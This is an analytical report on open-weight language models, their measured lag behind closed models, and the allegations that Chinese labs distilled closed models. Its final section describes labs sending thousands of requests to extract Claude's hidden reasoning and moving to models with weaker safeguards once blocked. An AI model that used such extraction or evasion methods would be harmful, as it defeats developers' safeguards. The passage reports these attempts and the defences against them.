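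So an outside group got more out of the base model than its developer had, at least in mathematics and code. The group was working some months later and had better public data, so the result doesn't show that its method was better. Scores were still rising when the run ended, and much larger open-weight models remained ahead on science questions.

The team released the weights, the training software, the recipe and the environments, which are the packaged tasks used in training. It also confirmed that the mismatch between the generating and updating programs matters, since it could make a run crash after several days. To address this, the team ignored tokens on which the two programs disagreed too much. Prime Intellect has since worked on software for much larger models. Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, lists a June 2026 post on running the company's training software at trillion-parameter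 scale.

### Olmo 3 and other fully open models

INTELLECT-3 depended on Z.ai for pretraining and on DeepSeek for worked examples of reasoning. The Allen Institute for AI, which had made Tülu 3, did its own pretraining for *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It released the data, the code and saved copies of the models from every stage of development, including pretraining.

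In the institute's tests, its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B despite being trained on a sixth as much text. That is a strong result for a non-profit, but Qwen3-32B was an open-weight model already several months old, not one of the best closed models of late 2025.

Olmo 3 may be more valuable as a research tool. The release includes RL-Zero 7B, which the institute trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Researchers can search the training text for test questions, which a decisive experiment on new abilities would require. They can also start the same reinforcement learning from different points in pretraining.

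Other groups have since published similar releases. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss project, comes with its training data, code and a saved copy of the model from each stage after pretraining, and users can switch its reasoning on or off. Open training also no longer requires NVIDIA hardware. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on AMD processors with open-source software in the stages before reinforcement learning, and with another open-source package for reinforcement learning itself.

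### NVIDIA's Nemotron models

The chip company NVIDIA is now the largest supplier of open training material. It has released weights, training software, recipes and much of the data for its Nemotron models. NVIDIA profits when more people train models, so it has a commercial reason to publish what a rival developer might keep secret. INTELLECT-3's fine-tuning data came largely from an NVIDIA collection.

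*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) compares imitation with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA fine-tuned one copy of the model for about three passes through the data and then applied reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned another copy for about five passes, until that copy stopped improving. The first copy matched or beat the second in every subject tested. In Sagtani and Garg's very small experiment, reinforcement learning added almost nothing after training on good demonstrations, but NVIDIA's result suggests that this doesn't hold for larger runs with more varied tasks.

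*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the newest models, which date from October 2026. Super has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token. NVIDIA started from the previous Super model and trained it on a trillion tokens to imitate the predictions of the base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, its largest model. Training Super in that stage took about $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. This is a small fraction of what V3-Base's pretraining required. The estimate leaves out the computation used to run the Ultra base model and to build both it and the previous Super model.

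Super solved 51.8 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether an agent can make changes to real software projects. Ultra solved fewer, although it uses about 4.6 times as many parameters per token.

The table summarises what each project built and released.

| Model | Date | Parameters (used per token) | Starting point | Reported hardware | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | 32B | QwQ-32B | central cluster and volunteers' machines, two weeks | weights, code, tasks |
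| INTELLECT-3 | Nov. 2025 | 106B (12B) | GLM-4.5-Air-Base | 512 H200s, two months | weights, code, environments |
| Olmo 3 | Nov. 2025 | 7B and 32B | own pretraining | – | weights, all stages, data, code |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Oct. 2026 | 120B (12B) | Nemotron 3 Super | – | weights, base model, much of the data, recipes |

The main comparisons for all four are with other open models. These comparisons show how well open pipelines compete with one another but give little evidence of how far those pipelines trail the best closed models of the same date.

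### Tasks for agents

The early replications needed only a text file of problems with known answers. Developers now also train models as agents that run commands, search the web and edit files. Such training requires an environment, which in Senghaas and colleagues' design consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for running the interaction and a program that scores the result.

One of INTELLECT-3's environments gives the model a copy of a software project and a description of a bug in it. The model can run commands and edit files for up to 200 turns, and the project's own tests then check whether the fix worked. For this environment, the company stored more than 20,000 container images (packaged software setups that run in isolation), each with a project installed. For simpler coding tasks, it ran over 4,000 containers at once. Standard software for managing containers took up to 2.5 seconds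 per command at that scale, so the company built a replacement, which it runs as a cloud service.

Another group can download such an environment but may not get the same results. The software has to install and behave the same way on different hardware. INTELLECT-3's web research tasks rely on a commercial search service, and both the service and the web pages change over time. Scoring is also less certain, even for mathematics, where the team found that its checking program rejected enough correct answers to justify a second check by a language model.

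Long interactions are also slow. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) recommends training on all task types at once, instead of one after another as NVIDIA had done. But for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA moved software engineering into a separate stage because those rollouts took so long that they held up the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that agents trained in one type of environment tend to overfit to its way of giving rewards, and that NVIDIA used 21 environment configurations and 1.2 million rollouts for Nemotron 3 Super.

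Open collections of environments are growing. Prime Intellect's public Environments Hub opened in August 2025 and had more than 500 environments three months later. NVIDIA publishes its own collection, NeMo Gym. Language models can also write environments. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to invent reasoning puzzles from about 100 keywords and write programs that generate and check them. After filtering, 418 environments remained. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them raised its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 65.9 to 75.2 percent.

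The method is cheap, but the puzzles need only a single written answer, without the container images, tools or long interactions that make agent tasks expensive. The researchers took many of their keywords from BIG-Bench Hard itself, so the model's improvement on AIME 2024, from 9.8 to 14.0 percent, is better evidence than its improvement on BIG-Bench Hard. They also relied on a closed model to write the environments.

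Surge AI, which sells training data, instead paid experts to build tasks. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) used five datasets of these tasks to train NVIDIA's model with CISPO, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. The model's score rose from 63.9 to 70.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and from 14.8 to 27.5 on AutomationBench.

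Surge AI stands to benefit from these results, and it built four of the twelve benchmarks it reports. However, NVIDIA's own figure of 62.7 percent on Terminal-Bench supports the starting score that Surge AI reports for that benchmark. The model, the update rule and the idea of training on checkable tasks were all public, so the gains came from the tasks themselves, which a developer can keep private even if it publishes its weights and algorithm.

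## Measured delays between closed and open models

The developers of INTELLECT-3, Olmo 3 and Nemotron mostly compared their models with other open ones. Researchers measure how far open models trail the best closed models by estimating the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates published in 2026 range from about two months to well over half a year. Much of that spread comes from the choice of tests, reference models and dates.

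### R1's lag

Suppose an open-weight model has score $S$ and its weights became public on date $D$. Let $T(S)$ be the first date on which the public could use a closed model that scored at least $S$. The lag at release is

$$L = D - T(S).$$

DeepSeek released R1's weights on 20 January 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1's lag at 130 days on a scale that combines many tests, which is the time since OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. On AIME 2024 alone, however, o1-preview scored 44.6 percent and R1 scored 79.8, so o1-preview is the wrong model to count from. The full o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024, was at R1's level, with 79.2 percent. Counted from that date, the lag was 46 days.

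The full o1 scored 75.7 percent on GPQA Diamond. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured a lower score for R1, 72.6 percent, and a higher one, 81.3 percent, for the updated version that DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that after 11 months no open model, including both versions of R1, had matched o1 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks.

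| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | full o1, 5 Dec. 2024 | R1, 20 Jan. 2025 | 46 days |
| AIME 2024 | o1-preview, 12 Sept. 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, late Nov. 2024 | about 11 weeks |
| Combined scale | o1-preview, 12 Sept. 2024 | R1, 20 Jan. 2025 | 130 days |
| GPQA Diamond | full o1, 5 Dec. 2024 | updated R1, 28 May 2025 | at most 174 days |
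| WeirdML | o1 models, from Sept. 2024 | none by Aug. 2025 | over 11 months |

All five rows are defensible. The 46-day figure is for competition mathematics, which is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers, and the WeirdML figure is for a kind of task that few developers train for. A combined scale gives a figure between these two because it averages over both kinds of task.

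### Lags counted in days

Raschka applied the same method to major open-weight releases from May 2024 to December 2026. The scores came from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The company designed this index to put models released years apart on one scale, whereas its better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions.

Several flagship open models were roughly two to six months behind closed ones on the day their weights came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, before reasoning models existed. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, was 95 days behind in July 2026. That figure matches the time from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April to 27 July, the date Moonshot had promised for K3's weights. Moonshot had opened K3 to users on 16 July, and counting to that date would shorten the lag to 84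 days.

Moonshot released the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as K3's base with substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. This account comes from the company, but if it is right, Moonshot kept pace with the closed frontier for three months without pretraining a new model.

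A lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on this scale, and its lag had reached 93 days. If no better open-weight model appears, the lag will pass R1's 130 days on 10 January 2027. A leading open model's lag is therefore shortest at release, and on a random day the lag will usually be longer than the figure measured then.

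Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, was 175 days behind closed models when Amazon released its weights on 1 December. Ergo scores higher than Kimi K3 on this scale, but its lag is nearly twice as long because it was released four months later.

Ergo is also a newcomer. Lambert's October 2026 timeline of important open-weight models lists only Chinese models after OpenAI's gpt-oss of August 2025. Most estimates of the open-weight lag in 2026 have therefore measured how far Chinese companies trail American ones. Raschka puts the Chinese and US open-weight leaders about three months apart.

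On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The 93-day delay is the time since a closed model first reached 337. None of the measured delays shows how long an open-weight model will take to reach 368, which will be unknown until one does.

### Averages and fitted trends

Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own combined scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Old and new models rarely take the same tests, so such scales need a way to compare them indirectly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for this that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. The method can place two models on the same scale even if they have no tests in common, as long as results from other models link them.

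In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of 3 months, or about 7 points on its scale. In May 2026, it reported an average lag of 4 months, or 8 points, since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a slight widening. The change from 7 to 8 points is not evidence of widening, because Epoch re-estimates the scale as results come in. In October it compared 7 points to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the May table those models are less than 3 points apart.

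The lag for an individual model is also very uncertain, which the average doesn't show. In the May table, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Epoch's interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score is at the lower end, GPT-5 had matched it in August 2025, and the lag is more than eight months. If it is at the upper end, K2.6 was ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, which was only six weeks old. Errors in the scale probably shift many models' scores together, so the real uncertainty about the lag is smaller than this, but a one-month difference between two averages is still weak evidence of a trend.

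METR, a US non-profit, uses a more concrete measure, the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models from the middle of that year were at the level of frontier models from late 2024, a lag of roughly half a year or somewhat more. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of METR's task length. By that rule, an 8-point gap means closed models can handle tasks about three times as long as open models can ($2^{8/5} \approx 3$), although the rule may no longer hold after the re-estimates.

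Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted a trend to METR's data and estimated a delay of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The estimate is from version 1.1 of Mozilla's report on open AI, published on 15 September 2026. It agrees with Epoch's average, but METR has little data on open models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases, and the forum user louismegatron found no Chinese models in the spring 2026 version of the dataset. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

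*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, examines how long open models take to catch up with the first closed model of each era. The researchers divided the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. They chose tests that were popular in each era and ran most of them themselves, using software and hardware from the time of each open model's release. They found that the catch-up time halved with each new era.

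In their account, a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, rivals work out how (partly by training on its outputs, a disputed practice), and the gap closes until the next jump. Using old tests for old models avoids comparisons on tests that one model can't do at all. But the three eras include only two halvings, and the firm chose where each era begins. The first model of an era is also an easier target than the current frontier, since closed laboratories usually have better models by the time an open one catches up. Their result is therefore compatible with Epoch's steady or slightly growing average.

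### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI runs its own tests, some of which are not public. Its report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model released in November 2025, shows how much the measured delay depends on the subject. K2 Thinking scored 93.1 percent on a set of Stanford mathematics contest problems, while GPT-5, released three months earlier, scored 91.8 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, K2 Thinking scored 56.2 percent, below the 66.7 percent scored by Claude Opus 4, which was released more than five months earlier.

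CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the frontier, twice the average lag that Epoch reported the same month. CAISI fitted one ability level per model using 16 benchmarks and 35 models. In this fit, model $i$ solves task $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then converts abilities to a chess-style rating on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro's rating was 800 and GPT-5.5's was 1,260. The gap of 460 points makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 has an 80 percent chance of solving, V4 Pro would have a chance of about 22 percent.

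On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The individual scores in CAISI's evaluation help explain the difference.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
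| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4 Pro was within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on the public mathematics, science and software tests, but 33 to 39 points behind on the other three. DeepSeek may have trained for the well-known tests, deliberately or by using similar problems, or it may have reported the tests on which its model did well. Both explanations fit the scores. The hacking exercises, where V4 Pro was also far behind, are public, so secrecy can't be the only difference between the two groups of tests.

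CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the US lead, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance. It also ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to have caused the low results.

### GLM-5.2 under six measures

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups tested it within weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) placed it on a single version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks in short exercises and in simulated company networks.

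| Measure | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, coding | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | under 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

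Every row uses the same weights and release date. The developer's figure is the lowest, and the highest comes from a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks to test on and can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. GLM-5.2 nonetheless had the same weakness on PortBench, CAISI's private software test. It scored 42 percent, compared with 61 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the two models Z.ai had placed it between.

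Kimi K3 got a similarly mixed reception a month later. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a public ranking for building web pages. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. In a joint cyber evaluation the same month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found K3 well below the best US models.

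### Limits of the measurements

A test stops distinguishing between models once nearly all of them score close to 100 percent. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on OTIS-AIME 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 100, so a lag measured on that exam would be short however much the models differ in mathematical ability. The early evidence about R1 relied heavily on exams of this kind, which were hard in January 2025 but could no longer show much of a gap by 2026.

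Closed laboratories also have models that the public can't use. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch's table. DeepSeek released R1 between those dates, so o3 already existed when R1 appeared to have caught up with OpenAI. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the listed scores earlier with private models. The lag in knowing how to build such a model is therefore longer than the lag between releases, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

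Models with the same average score can also differ in reliability. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the 32-step network attack, and it completed one. The two best closed models completed 6 and 7 out of 10. Measured by first success, an open-weight model had caught up, but measured by average progress it was far behind, reaching step 17 compared with 28.5. louismegatron argues that some Chinese models can match leading US ones on METR's tasks if they get two attempts, and still cost less. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but this assumption fails for a task the model never solves. As with pass@k, someone also has to recognise the successful attempt.

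Open models often cost less to use, but the difference depends on which models are compared. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Pro's costs ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

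A short lag also doesn't mean that people can use the model for practical work. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. That judgement about R1 is surely too sweeping, but R1 matched o1 on exams, which are different from such work. The largest open-weight models are also far too big for a personal computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less, a much longer lag than for flagship releases.

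### The longer lag of fully open models

All these figures concern open-weight models, few of which are fully open. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

None of the measurements above tracks fully open models separately, so their lag has to be estimated from individual releases. The only reasoning model in Lambert's list of fully open projects is Olmo 3, which came out in November 2025, 14 months after o1-preview. R1 took 4 months. These intervals measure when each type of model first appeared, not when it matched o1-preview's scores, and Olmo 3 may well have been better than o1-preview. On performance, Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model came close to Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had released seven months earlier. At that size, a fully open model was about seven months behind one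 with only open weights, which was itself behind the closed frontier. A group that wants to inspect or repeat every stage of training has to accept a delay of perhaps a year or more, although this estimate is based on only one model.

### The trend since R1

The table lists the main estimates in order of publication.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2025 | task length, mid-2025 DeepSeek models | roughly half a year or more |
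| Epoch AI | Oct. 2025 | average on a combined index | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | average on a combined index | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | about 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | two open-weight models, cyber only | 4–7 months (6–10 through most of 2025) |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Aug. 2026 | time to match the first model of an era | halves with each era |
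| Mozilla | Sept. 2026 | trend fitted to METR's task lengths | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Oct. 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Dec. 2026 | single releases on a combined index | K3.1 Pro 64 days, Ergo 175 |

Only comparisons within one row, or between rows from the same source and method, can show how the lag has changed over time, and their results conflict. In Raschka's figures, the lag of the leading Chinese releases fell from R1's 130 days to 95 and then 64. The lag AISI measured in cyber capabilities also shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. CAISI's estimate fell from 8 months to about 6 between two reports, although they covered different models. Epoch's average rose from 3 months to 4. On Epoch's test of furniture assembly from photographs, which few developers are likely to train for, open-weight models were about 7 months behind in September 2026.

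The best open releases have probably come somewhat closer to the frontier since R1, but the typical lag is still several months and has not clearly narrowed. It is shorter on popular tests and longer on private tests and long tasks. Open developers have had to improve quickly just to stay that close. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap in cyber ability has broadly held, and that the open model performs about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed model from June 2026. AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in cyber ability that spring, and by November anyone could download a model at the level closed developers reached after those jumps.

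## Disclosures and disputes about copying from closed models

The measured lags show how soon open-weight models catch up, but not whether their developers could do so without using closed models. A developer that trains on the outputs of closed models needs a better model to query, so its progress should slow if the closed laboratories slow down or cut off its access. If it relies on its own data and experiments instead, it could keep going and might overtake the closed laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of copying on a large scale, though most of the public evidence comes from the accusers.

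### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI began raising concerns about distillation privately soon after R1's release, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

In September 2025, DeepSeek gave a detailed account of R1's training data in the supplement to its peer-reviewed paper. It said it had not deliberately included the web pages with OpenAI answers in V3-Base's pretraining text, and that it had used its own models to help with later steps. DeepSeek-V3 helped to rewrite and translate R1-Zero's solutions, and DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote candidate tests for 7,655 programming contest problems. If this account is complete, which outsiders can't check without the data, OpenAI's models influenced R1 only indirectly, through the web.

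OpenAI took its complaint to Congress on 12 February 2026, in a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US laboratories. The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. Bloomberg's account of the memo is about the training of R1's successor, so the memo is weak evidence of how DeepSeek made R1.

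Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic based the attributions on network addresses and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

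In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. China replied that its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes outside researchers who objected that evidence of distillation was lacking, and some who pointed to technical innovations in the model.

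The most detailed accusations came in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). Anthropic named seven Chinese developers and reported far larger volumes of copying than before. It also said that Alibaba had used Claude's written reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

In a joint cybersecurity advisory the same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, calling distillation the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. They said DeepSeek had used it to train R1 and V3, and that the published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the copied data.

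The agencies list twelve US models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after R1. GPT-5, for instance, appeared in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so. The list also omits o1, the model R1 matched. It includes GPT-4o, which was available early enough for DeepSeek to have used it in some parts of R1's training. But GPT-4o was so much weaker at contest mathematics that R1 is very unlikely to have learned that skill by imitating it.

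China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 9 September. A spokesperson called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). In the reported remarks, the spokesperson did not address the volumes.

The accused companies have said less. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the June accusation. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime was later one of the seven companies in Anthropic's September report. The charge of a double standard also carries some weight outside China, and Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint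 with the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That charge is relevant to whether the copying was wrong, but it doesn't show how much the copied text helped.

### What the volumes amount to

DeepSeek used about 805,000 examples to distill R1 into its six smaller models. The table compares Anthropic's figures with that set.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Multiple of R1's distillation set |
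|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | before late Feb. 2026 | over 150,000 | 0.2 |
| Moonshot | before late Feb. 2026 | over 3.4 million | 4 |
| MiniMax | before late Feb. 2026 | over 13 million | 16 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, Mar.–Apr. 2026 | over 400,000 | 0.5 |
| Alibaba | 22 Apr.–5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million | 36 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | over 151 million | 188 |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | over 23 million | 29 |
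| Z.ai | 17 days, June–July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | over 12.1 million | 15 |

The two Alibaba rows overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. All the figures come from Anthropic. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from SCSP, a US think tank that supports a tougher response, describes the earlier figures as Anthropic's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

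Even the smallest volume would matter if the exchanges were good training examples. The s1 model needed only 1,000 solutions, far fewer than DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges. OpenThoughts3 and AM, two of the large open datasets of 2025, had 1.2 million and 1.4 million examples.

But an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. An agent fixing a software bug may send a new request after every command. If each task took 200 requests, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cover about 755,000 tasks, slightly fewer than the examples in R1's set. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of them for training.

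If true, this last allegation also affects how to read benchmark scores, because a tester who queries a company's own service can't be sure which model answers. Anthropic makes a similar claim about DeepSeek and some users of coding tools. There is no evidence that either company did this during a published evaluation, and tests on downloaded weights, like the one CAISI ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, avoid this uncertainty.

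### How much copying contributes

In February, Anthropic wrote that the advances of these laboratories "depend in significant part" on capabilities extracted from US models. It concluded that the advances are therefore no evidence against export controls on AI chips, a policy it has long supported. Anthropic can tell from its logs how much these companies queried Claude, but not how good Qwen or Kimi would have been without Claude's answers.

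tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, start from a different question, which is how large the gap would be if US laboratories slowed down. They separate homegrown capabilities, which come from domestic computing power, talent and data, from those derived from the United States. The second group includes distillation, but also smuggled processors, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff, and the use of US models to speed up research. They argue that distillation deserves particular attention because its influence is plausibly significant and it is comparatively fixable. That is an argument about where effort would pay off, so it can be right even if distillation is not the largest item on the list.

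A pause at the frontier would also slow the labs behind it if copying from closed models matters as much as claimed, but would let them catch up if they developed most of their capability themselves.

One can also argue that copying no longer drives progress, even if it once helped. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so training can continue where no teacher model is available. Moonshot says it got from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro mainly by doing much more reinforcement learning. Microsoft says it reached a high level without distilling other developers' models. Developers with little computing power can also use what they have more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and describes efficiency as one way for companies like these two to stay close to the frontier.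 DeepSeek did so on some benchmarks in January 2025.

That case is strongest for R1, because OpenAI had hidden o1's chain of thought and R1-Zero's training needed only questions and checkable answers. It is weaker for the models of 2026. A developer can also use a closed model to support reinforcement learning, so moving away from imitation doesn't by itself make the developer independent of closed models. According to Anthropic's two disclosures, DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers, and Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments. Xiaomi prepared data for both reinforcement learning and imitation.

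Benchmark trends don't settle the matter either. SCSP estimates from Epoch AI's chart that the gap between the best US and Chinese models was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points when R1 came out, and 9 points by November 2025. The US agencies say copying spread to more companies during 2025, while the gap was growing. That doesn't fit well with the idea that copying is the main source of Chinese developers' progress, but the gap might have grown faster without it. SCSP concludes that these data can't separate the developers' own progress from gains due to distillation.

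The evidence on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is similarly mixed. Anthropic says that before releasing the model, Z.ai ran a campaign to copy the hacking abilities of another US laboratory's best model. Epoch AI nonetheless found in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The campaign may have done little, or the model might have been further behind without it.

Copying has probably shortened the lag for some of these models, because small sets of good examples help so much in controlled tests and the alleged volume of copying is so large. The public evidence is not enough to support the stronger claim that copying is the core of Chinese AI development, and for the original R1 most of the evidence is against it.

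### Hidden reasoning as a defence

The chain of thought is probably the most valuable thing to copy from a reasoning model. In the LIMO experiments, training a Qwen model on 817 long solutions that included checks of earlier steps greatly improved it, while training it on 100,000 conventional worked solutions made it worse. A laboratory that shows only a finished answer withholds much of what makes such examples useful.

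OpenAI has hidden the raw chain of thought since o1. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning and keeps the original encrypted, and it added a further protection for the encrypted text with Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic also runs classifiers to detect extraction attempts, and may require users it suspects to prove their identity. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering answers when a company suspects copying, so that the copied text is less useful.

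Anthropic reports that summaries make stolen transcripts less useful, but does not say by how much. Its other observations suggest that the defences make copying harder but do not stop it. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 trial requests for Claude's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Z.ai gave up on copying Fable's hacking abilities after the safeguards degraded its attempts, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. The laboratory with the strictest safeguards may therefore protect its own model without preventing others from copying the same ability from a different one.

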